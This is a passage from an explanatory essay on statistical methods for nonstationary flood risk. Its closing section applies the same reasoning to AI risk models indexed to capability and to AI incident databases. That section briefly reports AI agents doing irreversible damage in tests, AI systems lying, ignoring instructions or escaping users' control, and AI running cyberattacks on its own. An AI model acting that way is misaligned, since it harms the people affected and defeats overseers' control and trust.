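Here k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability (or probability density) of the record under the fitted model. The model with the lower score is preferred. On average, ln L overstates how well the model would fit a second record from the same conditions by about 1 for each parameter. The 2k penalty guards against overfitting by correcting for this.

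For a straight line, AIC is closely related to the break-even rule. Adding a slope reduces −2 ln L by about the square of the ratio of the estimated slope to its standard error. AIC selects the line when this square exceeds its penalty of 2, which means the estimate is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. This threshold is higher than the break-even rule's 1 standard error because the estimate contains its own error. The squared estimate is on average the true slope squared plus the standard error squared. At the break-even point these two terms are equal, so their sum is twice the standard error squared.

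So AIC is a sensible attempt to apply the rule when the true slope is unknown. When the years are independent, it still selects a trend in about one in six records that have none. BIC, which replaces 2k with k ln n, is stricter. With 30 years of data, it selects a trend only if the estimated slope is at least about 1.8 standard errors from zero.

These criteria can still prefer a trend that later fails. The likelihood they use usually treats years as independent. If H is really 0.8, AIC will choose a nonexistent trend in nearly half of 30-year records and well over half of 100-year ones. The penalty also counts only the parameters in the chosen model, not the number of models tried. If an analyst tries ten unrelated covariates, and AIC has a one-in-six chance of preferring each one to a constant mean, the chance that it prefers at least one is over 80%.

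A more basic problem is that AIC estimates how well a model would predict a second record from the same years as the first, while an engineer needs predictions for later years. In the artificial series by Koutsoyiannis and Montanari, the first 100 values contain a single jump from about 1.8 to 3.5. On those values, a rising line has a better AIC score than a constant mean by about 87 points, which is overwhelming by the usual standards. The line reaches 5.5 at step 200, seven standard deviations above the average level of the process, but the actual series dropped at step 120. A model with a jump would have scored better still, and would have predicted 3.5. All three models can describe the first 100 values, but they make different predictions for later values, which AIC has no data to test.

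Small differences in score are even less decisive. At Delfzijl and one other site, the more complex models generally scored slightly worse, but *Neglecting Model Structural Uncertainty Underestimates Upper Tails of Flood Hazard* argues that differences of about one point are no reason to dismiss them. It averages the models instead, giving two of the nonstationary ones weights of roughly 20 to 30% each. Averaging is similar to using part of a fitted slope, and it seems better than choosing a single model because of a one-point difference.

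### A narrow interval in the wrong place

Milly and colleagues could reply that precision is worth little if the estimate is wrong. *Bayesian Characterization of Uncertainties Surrounding Fluvial Flood Hazard Estimates* suggests how large the error might be. In one comparison, the 100-year river level was more than 1.5 metres, or 16%, higher with a nonstationary model than with a stationary one. The paper describes the stationary estimate as biased downwards, but that follows only if the nonstationary model is right. The nonstationary model also had a wider interval.

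The break-even calculation supports the reply more than one might expect. If floods in the 30-year example really are growing by 0.021σ a year, the two estimates of the mean are equally accurate. Yet fifteen years after the record ends, the trend line's 95% interval contains the true mean 95% of the time, while the stationary model's much narrower interval contains it less than one time in ten. Even at 0.01σ a year, where the constant mean is clearly the more accurate estimate, its interval contains the true mean only about two times in three.

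Mean squared error also treats an estimate that is too high and one that is too low as equally bad. People behind a levee would not. Suppose that engineers build levees to the estimated 100-year flood, using 30 years of normally distributed data. The average chance that a flood overtops the levee in a given year, 15 years after the record ends, is then:

| True slope per year | Constant mean | Fitted line |
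|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 3.1% |
| 0.01σ | 2.8% | 3.1% |
| 0.021σ | 5.2% | 3.1% |
| 0.04σ | 12% | 3.1% |

The intended failure rate is 1%. Both methods exceed it even when their assumptions hold, because building a levee too low adds more risk than building it too high by the same amount removes. If floods grow by 0.04σ a year, a levee based on a constant mean fails about four times as often as one based on a trend. The constant mean is safer only if floods are growing by less than about 0.011σ a year, roughly half the slope at which the two methods have equal mean squared errors. If floods are declining, using a constant mean makes levees higher than necessary, which wastes money but doesn't endanger people.

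The break-even slope therefore favors the stationary model too much when floods are more likely to grow than to shrink and underestimating them is worse than overestimating them. Adding a trend is still unjustified for a river with no reason to have one, because the trend line doubles the risk in the first row.

Serinaldi and Kilsby would answer that a stationary model should include an allowance for persistence. This helps considerably: with H = 0.8 and 30 years of data, the 95% interval for the mean extends about 1.0σ on either side, which covers a trend of 0.021σ a year for the first 15 years after the record ends. It doesn't cover a trend of 0.04σ a year for that long. The interval also doesn't widen with time, because the model assumes a constant mean, so 50 years after the record ends it covers a trend of only about 0.015σ a year.

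## How trend models predict data they have not seen

Adding a trend improves accuracy only if the true slope is larger than its standard error, and nobody can observe the true slope. But hydrologists can test how often fitted trends help by hiding part of each record and predicting it from the rest. Two large studies did this, one with American floods and the other with long rainfall records from around the world. In both, models that extended a trend usually predicted worse than simpler ones.

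### Splitting flood records in half

Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, took 1,250 US records of annual maximum flow and split each one in half. They fitted the log-Pearson Type III distribution to the first half, once with constant parameters and once with parameters that changed over time. They then predicted the second half in three ways:

- The stationary model kept the constant parameters.
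- The extrapolated model continued the trend through the second half.
- The updated stationary model used the trend only up to the end of the first half, and then held the parameters at their latest values.

Annual floods on the Moose River averaged 2,250 cubic feet per second from 1947 to 2014, so the stationary model would predict the same average for 2050. The other two models use a line through the averages of the record's two halves. The updated model would predict the line's value in 2014, about 2,500, and the extrapolated model would predict its value in 2050, about 2,780.

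The stationary model gave the best predictions overall in the 2017 study, and the extrapolated trend was rarely the best. But the updated model was much better than the other two on rivers where people had physically altered the watershed (the land that drains into the river) during the first half of the record. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues recommend it for estimating current flood risk on such rivers.

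The break-even calculation helps to explain this. As before, the record has n independent years with scatter σ and slope b, and we want the mean d years after its middle. If the record ends e years after its middle, the updated model's mean squared error is

σ²/n + σ²e²/S + b²(d − e)²

where S has the same meaning as before. The second term comes from the error in the slope, which stops growing when the record ends. The third is the change after the record ends, which the model ignores. With 30 years of data, the typical errors 15 years after the end of the record (in units of σ) are:

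| True slope per year | Constant mean | Updated stationary | Extended line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.65 |
| 0.01σ | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| 0.021σ | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 0.04σ | 1.19 | 0.70 | 0.65 |

The updated model is never the worst of the three, and it is the best if the true slope is between about 0.6 and 1.7 standard errors. The extended line is the best only if the slope is steeper than that and the change continues at the same rate. Changes to a watershed often stop, as when a town runs out of land to build on, or a dam fills and then holds back about the same share of every flood. If the change stops when the record does, the updated model has no bias, while the extended line's bias keeps growing.

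Ignoring the change is risky on such rivers too. *Parsimonious Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis*, a 2016 Tufts University thesis, examines two highly urbanized watersheds with flood records of 75 and 77 years. Leaving out the obvious trend in the mean made the 100-year flood estimate significantly too low. That comparison measures how well a model describes the years already on record, but it shows why a plain stationary model did badly in altered watersheds.

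An earlier version of the split-record study, *Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015), was more favourable to trend models. It compared only the stationary and extrapolated models, using 1,548 records. Among records with a trend, the stationary model predicted better in about 70% of cases, but the trend model was always better for those longer than 55 years.

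This exception is doubtful. Half of a 56-year record is 28 years, and a slope fitted to so few years has enough error that some of the trend models should have failed by chance. If the researchers used whole records to decide which ones had a trend, they included the years they were predicting, which would favour the trend model. The 2017 study, which concluded that extrapolation was rarely the best choice, is a better guide.

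The conference study also identified which rivers had changed by using measures of how the watershed worked, rather than trends in the floods. One such measure was the runoff coefficient, the share of the rain that ends up in the river. With this method, the trend model's predictions improved markedly. This fits the view of Serinaldi and colleagues that evidence of a change should come from outside the flood record, although the runoff coefficient is partly based on the river's flow.

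There is still little evidence on how best to update flood estimates. *Simulation experiments comparing nonstationary design-flood adjustments based on observed annual peak flows* (2022), from the US Geological Survey, notes that few studies have rigorously compared methods that allow for changes in both the average flood and its variability. Another Survey report, *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*, examines a method for gauges in nine states, from Montana to Michigan, whose records show trends or sudden shifts. The method fits a regression line to the annual peaks and estimates the 100-year flood from it. An engineer who uses the line's value for the latest year is in effect using an updated stationary model.

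### Sixty long rainfall records

A split record gives only one test per river. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis (2020), in *Projecting the future of rainfall extremes*, got many tests from each record by moving through it year by year. They used the 60 longest daily rainfall records they could find, all of them covering more than 150 years. At each step they predicted the next 30 years using only the data available up to then. (One of the paper's reviewers was Robert Hirsch, who had co-written the 2008 article.)

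They compared four predictions. The local mean is the average of the latest 30 years, and the global mean is the average of all the years so far. The local and global trends are straight lines fitted to the same two sets of years and extended over the next 30. For each prediction they calculated the root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual values. For the annual maximum of daily rainfall, the average errors were:

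| Prediction | Average error | Compared with the local mean | Expected from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local mean | 16.00 mm | | |
| Global mean | 16.05 mm | 0.3% larger | 1% smaller |
| Global trend | 16.73 mm | 4.6% larger | 4% larger |
| Local trend | 18.76 mm | 17% larger | 17% larger |

The last column shows roughly what would happen if the years were independent and there were no trend. In that case, predicting single years from a 30-year average has a mean squared error of σ²(1 + 1/30). A fitted line adds the error in its slope. The average squared distance from the middle of the 30 fitted years to the 30 predicted ones is 975, so the line adds 975σ²/2,247.5, or 0.43σ², which makes its root mean square error 19% larger than the average's. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis averaged the root errors over many periods, which lowers the expected difference to about 17%.

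The measured penalty for using a local trend is almost exactly the penalty for fitting a slope to data that have none. A trend of 0.01σ a year at every station would have reduced the difference from 17% to about 12%. The trends in these rainfall maxima were probably too weak to be worth estimating from 30 years of data at one station. Two fitting methods that are less sensitive to unusual years didn't improve the predictions, so a few extreme storms didn't cause the penalty.

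The errors are mostly ordinary variation from year to year. If noise accounts for the results, even someone who knew the true mean would have had an average error of about 15.7 mm, only 0.3 mm less than the error of the local mean. The test can therefore show that a method is bad but can hardly distinguish between good ones. It does show that the local mean is more dependable than the local trend. The standard deviation of errors within a record averaged 3.0 mm for the local mean and 4.7 mm for the local trend.

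For total annual rainfall, the average errors were 149 mm for the local mean, 154 for the global mean, 155 for the global trend and 175 for the local trend. If the years were independent and the mean constant, the global mean should have been slightly more accurate than the local mean because it uses more data, and the global trend's error should have been about 5% larger than the global mean's. Instead, the global mean's error was 3% larger than the local mean's, and the global trend was almost as accurate as the global mean. Annual totals therefore seem to contain slow changes, and a line fitted to a century of data captures some of them. The test doesn't show whether these changes were natural swings or lasting trends.

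Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis also checked whether trends had become more useful as the planet warmed. They compared predictions for 1900–1929, 1930–1959, 1960–1989 and 1980–2009, each based on an earlier 30-year period, at about 50 stations. The local trend predicted no better in the latest period than in the earlier ones, and for annual totals it did slightly worse.

This is weaker evidence about warming than it seems. The study predicted 1980–2009 using trends fitted to data from 1950–1979, when global temperature hardly rose. Those trends couldn't have included the effect of later warming, even if that effect was large. A model that linked rainfall to temperature might have done better, but the study tested only trends over time.

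### Does the rainfall test support persistence?

Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis generated five artificial series of 10,000 values, with Hurst coefficients from 0.6 to 0.99, to see how their four predictions would perform on persistent data. They ran the same tests on the whole series and on pieces of 100 and 1,000 values.

The local mean predicted better than the local trend at every length and every level of persistence. The global trend also predicted poorly on the shortest pieces. In long series with H above 0.7, the local mean also beat the global mean, because recent values are a better guide to the next 30 than values from thousands of steps earlier. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis point out that the real rainfall records behave much like the pieces of 100 values.

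However, the local trend would also come last if the series had no persistence, so the size of its disadvantage is more informative than its rank. By a rough calculation, the local trend's average error should be about 17% larger than the local mean's if the years are independent, 23% larger under the Hurst–Kolmogorov model with H = 0.6, and 35% larger with H = 0.8. The actual figures were 17% for annual maxima, 17% for annual totals and 22% for the average rainfall on wet days, which suggest weak persistence at most. But a real trend would reduce the local trend's disadvantage, so stronger persistence combined with real trends could produce the same figures.

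Neither of the two large studies tested a fitted persistence model, which would have meant estimating H from the early part of a record and checking the resulting forecasts against the later part. Luke, Vrugt and colleagues compared versions of the log-Pearson distribution with and without changing parameters, while Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis compared means and straight lines. The claim that persistence models predict better than trends therefore has only indirect support, because it rests on simple averages beating trends and on a persistence model's best forecast being a kind of average.

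A direct test should check the width of the forecasts, because the main practical advantage of a persistence model is supposed to be that it represents uncertainty more accurately. If the years are independent, 95% of 30-year averages should fall within about 0.5σ of the average for the preceding 30 years. With persistence at H = 0.8, the range is about 1.0σ. Anyone with the 60 rainfall records could count how often the averages stayed within each range. A count that favoured the wider range would support planning for more uncertainty, but it would not prove that persistence was the cause, because a trend would also push some averages outside the narrower range.

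### Pooling many gauges

The rainfall test would have favoured models without local trends even if warming were strengthening rain at the rate the physics of water vapour suggests. Suppose that annual maxima increase by 7% per degree of warming, the climate warms by 0.2 °C a decade, and σ is a third of the average annual maximum. The maxima then rise by 0.14% a year, or about 0.004σ. With 30 years of data, the break-even slope is five times as large, at 0.021σ a year.

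Hydrologists can estimate a slope from many gauges together, which they call regional pooling. If 60 gauges had the same slope and independent errors, pooling them would divide the slope's standard error by √60, or nearly 8. The break-even slope would fall to 0.003σ, and the trend would be worth including. The actual gain is smaller because one storm can cause floods at many gauges, so their errors are not independent, and because the slopes may differ from place to place.

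*Bayesian Spatiotemporal Nonstationary Model Quantifies Robust Increases in Daily Extreme Rainfall* (Lu, Lee and Doss-Gollin, 2025) pools annual maxima from 181 stations on the western part of the US Gulf Coast. Each station has more than 30 years of data, and the records span 1889 to 2022. The main model is a GEV whose location and scale depend on the logarithm of the carbon dioxide concentration, which stands in for long-term warming. The strength of this effect can differ between stations but is assumed to vary smoothly across the map, so the estimates for stations with short records also use data from their neighbours.

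They compared it with a pooled stationary model and with a model that estimated the effect of carbon dioxide separately at each station. They fitted all three to the odd years and scored them on the even years, and then did the reverse. Lower scores are better:

| Score | Pooled, stationary | Pooled, with CO₂ | Separate stations, with CO₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score | 1.932 | 1.950 | 1.990 |
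| Quantile score, 10-year rainfall | 0.467 | 0.471 | 0.521 |
| Quantile score, 100-year rainfall | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.151 |

The logarithmic score is high when a model gave a low probability to what happened. The quantile score measures how well a model predicts a particular level, such as the 100-year rainfall. For that level, each inch by which an observation exceeds the prediction adds 99 times as much to the score as each inch by which it falls short.

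The two pooled models performed about equally well. The stationary one was slightly better on the logarithmic score and for 10-year rainfall, and the one with carbon dioxide was slightly better for 50-year and 100-year rainfall. The trend model fitted to each station separately was clearly the worst, with a 100-year score 47% higher than the pooled stationary model's. But Lu and colleagues didn't test a stationary model fitted to each station separately, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the trend and how much from not pooling. Some stations had as few as 15 years of data left after the split, which is very little for fitting any GEV.

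When every other year is left out, predicting the missing years is also easier for a trend model than predicting the future, because the model has data from just before and just after each missing year. An extended trend line has most of its error beyond the end of the record, which this test doesn't cover. Lu and colleagues also give estimates for 2050, but the tie therefore doesn't show that the pooled model would be as good as the stationary one for that year.

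But the tie isn't evidence that rainfall has stayed the same either. The pooled model with carbon dioxide estimates that 10-year and 100-year rainfall has increased by 10% to 35% since 1940, with the largest increases in coastal parts of southeast Texas and southeastern Louisiana. A 35% increase would matter to an engineer, yet the model that includes these increases scored nearly the same as a model that includes none.

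### Temperature and rainfall in the northeastern United States

The mathematician Holger Rootzén and his colleagues found stronger trends in the northeastern United States. Their model separates how often extreme rain falls from how much falls each time. If λ is the average number of days a year with rainfall above a high threshold u, the chance that a year's maximum stays at or below x is

exp{ −λ · [1 + ξ(x − u)/σᵤ]^(−1/ξ) }

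where the expression after λ is the share of those days with more than x. This is the GEV in a different form. Rootzén, Olafsdottir and colleagues, in *Rainfall trends in the USA*, let the logarithm of λ rise in a straight line with the smoothed temperature of the Northern Hemisphere. A single slope therefore changes both the location and the scale of the annual maxima.

They fitted this to 333 stations with at least 60 years of data. Extreme rain had become more frequent, but there was little sign that individual events had become larger. At many northeastern stations, the frequency rose by more than 150% per degree of warming. A 150% increase multiplies λ by 2.5, which would turn a 1% annual chance into almost 2.5%.

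That response is surprisingly strong. If the shape parameter is 0.12, which the group uses elsewhere to simulate such rainfall, and the scale is 30% of the location, the location rises by about 29% per degree of warming. Extra water vapour alone would raise it by about 7%. Changes in storms could explain some of the difference, and slow natural swings and the exaggeration from focusing on the largest estimates probably explain some too.

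Olafsdottir, Rootzén and Bolin (2023), in *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts*, scored the model against stationary ones on the same kind of data. The average logarithmic score, where higher is better, was −1.107 for the model with a trend in frequency, −1.108 for a GEV with a trend in location, and −1.129 for a stationary GEV. The frequency-trend model's advantage of 0.022 per year over the stationary GEV adds up to 1.3 over a 60-year record. AIC requires an extra parameter to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1, so the trend narrowly meets that requirement at a typical station.

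The parameters were fitted by maximum likelihood to the same annual maxima used for scoring, so an extra parameter had a built-in advantage. The researchers also made a fairer comparison by shuffling the temperatures among the years and refitting the model. The shuffled version has as many parameters yet scored worse at most stations, so the advantage of the real temperatures isn't just overfitting. But shuffling also breaks any coincidental match between the warming and a slow swing in the floods, so the comparison doesn't rule out persistence.

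### Covariates that describe the past

The clearest success for more complex models comes from Britain. For *Modelling non-stationary flood frequency in England and Wales using physical covariates* (2023), Faulkner, Longfield and colleagues fitted 88 candidate models at each of 375 river gauges, with records of 27 to 134 years. The covariates included annual and seasonal rainfall and two indices of air pressure over the Atlantic. A model with one of these physical covariates had the best BIC at 97% of the gauges, a model with time as the only covariate at 1%, and a model with no covariates at 2%.

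But most of these results do not favour a trend. The researchers removed any straight-line trend from each physical covariate before using it. At 61% of the gauges, the best model by BIC used one of these covariates without time, and such a model is stationary as long as its covariate is. Overall, the best model had no trend at about 63% of the gauges and included time at the other 37%.

False trends probably don't account for all of that 37% unless persistence is strong. If years were independent, BIC would add a nonexistent straight-line trend to about 5% of records with 48 years of data, the median in this study. Trying several kinds of trend would raise this figure, and so would persistence. Many of the gauges in that 37% were on steep rivers in wet areas, which agrees with other evidence that floods have increased in the north and west of England.

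A year's rainfall explains that year's flood well but can't predict it. The annual total even includes rain that fell after the flood. To estimate future floods, Faulkner and colleagues average over all the rainfall that might occur:

F(y) = ∫ F(y | x) f(x) dx

Here F(y | x) is the chance that the flood stays at or below y in a year with rainfall x, and f(x) is the probability density of the rainfall. If a flood had a 3% chance in wet years and a 0.5% chance in dry years, and half the years were wet, its overall chance would be 1.75%.

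After this averaging, the estimates for the end of the record were typically close to those from a stationary model, but at individual gauges the estimate of the 100-year flood ranged from 0.54 to almost 7 times the stationary one. At Leven Bridge in northern England, the largest flood in 48 years was 125 cubic metres per second. The stationary model gave a flood of that size a 38% chance of occurring at some point in the record and the model with covariates gave it nearly 80%, but we can't tell from a single record which was right.

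The study used BIC to compare all the models on the years used to fit them, so it doesn't show that covariates improve forecasts. It also cautions that using projected rainfall to predict future floods assumes that rainfall accounts for all of the change, whereas warming can also affect storm tracks, the intensity of short storms and how much water evaporates from the soil.

Berton and Rahmani (2025), in *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, searched the flood records of 84 US gauges, each covering more than 100 years, for a sudden shift. When they found one, they split the record there and fitted a separate log-Pearson distribution to each part. They concluded that using the part with the least nonstationarity gives more reliable estimates for floods up to the 25-year flood. On most of the 18 rivers with little human disturbance, the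 later part gave the higher estimates.

Using only the years after a shift resembles using a local mean, which did well in the rainfall study and in the calculations by Vogel and Kroll. But this depends on the shift being real, and the usual tests also detect shifts in series that are merely persistent. If the years are independent, discarding the first half of a 100-year record because of a false shift doubles the variance of the estimated mean. The convincing test would be to find the shift using only the first 70 years, say, and then check whether the segment after it predicts the last 30 years better than the full 70 do.

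### Rare floods and faster warming

Engineers care most about floods that rarely appear in these tests. A 30-year test period has a 26% chance of containing a 100-year flood. If the annual chance of such a flood had doubled to 2%, the figure would be 45%. A test on one river can't distinguish between these cases. Any score that uses all the annual maxima depends mainly on ordinary floods.

Widespread errors in a model are easier to detect with a large sample of rivers. Over 30 years, 1,250 rivers should have on average 375 floods above the true 100-year level, or 750 if the chance had doubled. That difference is large enough to detect, although neighbouring rivers often flood together and so provide less information than their number suggests. But an engineer couldn't tell from the total which rivers had changed. A model that is best on most rivers can still be badly wrong on some, as the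 plain stationary model was in altered watersheds.

There was also less warming in most of the hidden years than is likely in the coming decades. Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis reply that even a steady human influence doesn't rule out a stationary model. They cite an experiment in which De Luca and co-authors added trends as large as those in climate scenarios to a generator of artificial rainfall. The trends affected short bursts of rain, but over longer periods the variability hid them, and a stationary model described the extremes adequately.

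A change that is hard to see in the data can still matter for design. Suppose the climate warms by 0.3 °C a decade from now on and the other rainfall assumptions above still hold. The annual maxima then rise by about 0.006σ a year. If an engineer uses the average of a 30-year record, and the maxima were already rising during that record, the estimate of the mean annual maximum 50 years after the record ends will be about 0.4σ too low. For normally distributed maxima, the supposed 100-year rainfall then has an annual chance of about 2.7% instead of 1%. But a line fitted to the same 30 years would typically be wrong by 1.4σ, so the average is still the better estimate.

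Milly and colleagues could accept all of this, because the two large studies tested trends fitted to single records, not the climate component they propose. Testing that component in the same way, on unseen data from 1980–2009, would require a projection made in 1979 or earlier.

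## AI risk models that depend on a capability score, and the data behind them

Predicting how many serious AI incidents will happen in 2028 is much like the flood engineer's problem. The record covers only a few years, the counts are rising, and the future will probably differ from the past. Because AI systems keep getting more capable, some modellers tie the rate of harm to capability instead of the date. In a capability-indexed risk model, the rate or severity of AI harm depends on a score from a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) or on a capability index, which combines many benchmark scores into one.

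### The simplest form

Let λ be the expected number of incidents in a quarter and C the capability index. The simplest capability-indexed model is

ln λ = α + βC

The constant α sets the overall level, and each extra point on the index multiplies the expected number of incidents by e^β. If β is 0.05, a rise of 14 points doubles that number. Rootzén and his colleagues used the same form to model days of extreme rain, with temperature in place of C. The index is a covariate, and because it keeps rising, the model is nonstationary.

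This version leaves out how much people use AI. A fuller one adds a term for exposure, E, which might be the number of users or of tasks:

ln λ = ln E + α + βC

Now β describes the change in incidents per use. Without the extra term, β also absorbs the growth in use.

β also doesn't have to be positive. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) counted the tasks on which AI agents did damage in repeated tests. The smallest model did damage on seven tasks, while each of the four most capable models did damage on only one. The models also differed in their training, so this doesn't show that capability itself reduces damage. On the one task where it did damage, the most capable model did so irreversibly in about half of its runs.

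### Models built on expert estimates

Some of the most detailed examples come from SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management. In its pilot study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), cybersecurity experts estimated how much an AI model would help a criminal gang create and deploy malware against a large company. The researchers chose five puzzles from Cybench, a hacking benchmark. The fastest human teams had taken between 7 minutes and 5½ hours to solve them. For each puzzle, the experts assumed it was the hardest one the AI could solve and estimated the gang's chance of success. They then discussed their answers and revised them.

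Professional forecasters provided the starting estimate, a 25% chance of success without AI. The experts raised this to 30–35% with the models of the time and to 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Murray and his co-authors fitted a smooth curve to these answers, so their model does depend on a capability score, but the data behind it are opinions. Only seven experts answered every question, and the analysis excluded two people who had misunderstood what they were estimating.

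Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, extended the approach to nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model has the same basic structure:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Scores on two benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench, can change all four factors. Because the factors are multiplied together, the damage would roughly double if AI increased each one by 20%.

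The values without AI came from threat reports, past cases and expert review. Nine experts estimated the effect of AI for one of the nine models, and language models simulating experts supplied estimates on a larger scale. The simulated experts roughly agreed with the human ones about probabilities but often gave lower figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers. In seven of the nine models, the estimated risk was higher with the AI of the time than without it. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), gives a good reason to publish them anyway: a number is much easier to prove wrong than a word like "significantly".

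*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 specialists to explain why modellers rely so much on judgement. A benchmark can show that an AI system has a capability, but not how often people will use that capability to do harm. Incident reports seldom record what the AI contributed. The relationships between parameters are another difficulty, because their number grows quickly. Five parameters form 10 pairs, and ten form 45. Most current models assume that every pair is independent, which is rarely realistic. For example, an AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

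Insurers may start to use capability-indexed models too. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) propose in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers base prices partly on an AI system's scores in performance tests. The length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling about every four months, so data on past losses go out of date before an insurer has collected enough. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks.

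Few published models, if any, seem to estimate β by fitting incident counts to a capability index. *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models* (2025) projects real incident counts to 2030, but it uses dates and policy scenarios and has no measure of capability, so it is closer to a trend line fitted to a flood record.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

An analyst who wanted to fit β could use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calculates from many benchmarks. Each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness k, and a model with index C should score about

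1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A model whose index equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on that benchmark. Epoch AI estimates all the model indexes and benchmark difficulties together, so it can compare models that took different tests. The index also has no maximum, whereas Cybench can't separate two models that both solve all of its puzzles.

Epoch AI sets the scale arbitrarily, by giving two older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, scores of 130 and 150. This choice doesn't matter for a risk model, because doubling the scale would just halve β. The larger problems are that past scores can shift when new results come in and that the relationship between the index and the logarithm of harm may not be linear. When the index launched, a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling in the length of the tasks a model could complete. If incidents rose in proportion to that length,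 β would be ln 2 / 5, or about 0.14, and a 14-point rise would multiply incidents by about seven.

Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, the highest capability score has risen by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI estimated this rate by fitting a line to the scores of the 13 models that set records up to June 2026. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The line had predicted 168, with a 90% interval of about 164.5 to 174. Five months after the period used for the fit, the highest score was therefore 6 points above the trend, which is equal to about five months of progress.

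A high score on the index doesn't guarantee equally good performance at work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's two top-scoring models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

### How incidents get into a database

Epoch AI treats GPT-4, released in March 2023, as the first frontier model in its standard data. That leaves less than four years, or about 15 quarters, of incidents involving frontier models. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* goes back to 2012, but its early years cover other kinds of AI.

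The series comes from the AI Incident Database, which defines an incident as an alleged harm or near-harm in which an AI system is implicated. Anyone can submit a report, and most reports are news stories. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) explains that editors then decide by hand whether each report belongs to an incident already in the database. In October 2025 the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026).

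Many of these incidents have little to do with frontier models. By September 2026 the numbering on the AI Incident Database site had reached 1,697. No capability index would help to predict that entry, which is about a police officer in California who reportedly used licence-plate cameras to track a woman he was seeing.

Incident counts also depend heavily on who is counting. The OECD monitors the news for AI incidents and hazards, and found up to 844 in a single month of early 2024. The AI Incident Database recorded only 233 for the whole year. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that there is no agreement on whether near misses should count or whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Other high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used system for this.

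Every public database counts reports, so a rise may only mean that journalists are more interested. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* tries to correct for this with data on Google searches. It also adjusts for how much AI is used and for reporting delays, which can last for months. Delays strongly affect projections because the latest quarters have the most influence on the slope. If the last of eight quarters were still missing a fifth of its incidents, a projection two years ahead would be about a fifth too low.

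### What the counts imply

There is no published fit, but β can be estimated roughly. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) gives the Stanford AI Index's annual incident totals: 149 in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. The count rose by about 55% each year. The highest score on the Epoch index rose by 4 points between mid-2023 and mid-2024, and by 17.5 points over the following year. The first pair of increases implies a β of 0.117, and the second only 0.025.

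If the score rises another 28 points, incidents would multiply by 27 under the first value of β and double under the second. Uncertainty about GPT-4's score could explain part of the gap between the two values, but even at the bottom of Epoch AI's range for that score, the first β would be about double the second. Steady growth of 55% a year fits these three counts better than the index does.

Allowing for exposure could change the sign of β. Trout and his co-authors report that business spending on frontier AI more than quadrupled in 2025, so the number of reported incidents per dollar fell by over 60% while the index rose. Spending is a crude measure of use, and many of the incidents didn't involve frontier AI. Still, in their own comparison, use also grew faster than incidents, though the data were noisy.

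Cyberattacks fit the formula better. The website *AI Hacking Incidents* lists published reports of attacks in which the attackers used AI or probably did. It lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November, a rate of about 200 a year. The last two increases both imply a β of about 0.06, but the first implies one seven times as large. Since the index rose at a fairly steady pace after 2024, a trend in time would fit the later counts about as well.

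Incident counts can also jump when the index doesn't move. The Loss of Control Observatory, which has funding from the British government, collects reports of AI systems lying, ignoring instructions or escaping their users' control. It recorded more than 300 in July 2026, almost double June's number, according to The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026). Yet no model released in July set a new record on the Epoch index. People may have been using the June models more, or reporting more of what went wrong. A risk model whose only variable is C can't explain the jump.

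### Severe incidents

Policymakers worry most about severe harm, for which there is much less data. California's law on frontier AI, for instance, addresses risks of more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. In September 2026, Jackson and her co-authors wrote that the catastrophes these models are meant to anticipate had not happened, and that near misses were poorly documented. They contrasted this with flood risk, where modellers can check predictions against flood records.

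The AI Incident Database contains many minor cases. The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *Harm Taxonomy* uses a language model to rate each case for 13 types of harm, on a scale from negligible to catastrophic. Companies may know of far more incidents than the public does. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) cites a report by the news site Axios of at least tens of thousands of incidents involving AI agents. But most of these are not known to have caused harm outside the companies' systems, so they add little to the record of severe incidents.

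The number of incidents falls quickly as the category narrows. The *AI Hacking Incidents* site lists 289 cyberattacks. AI ran 25 of them on its own, all since the start of 2025, or about three a quarter. Some of those 25 may have done little damage.

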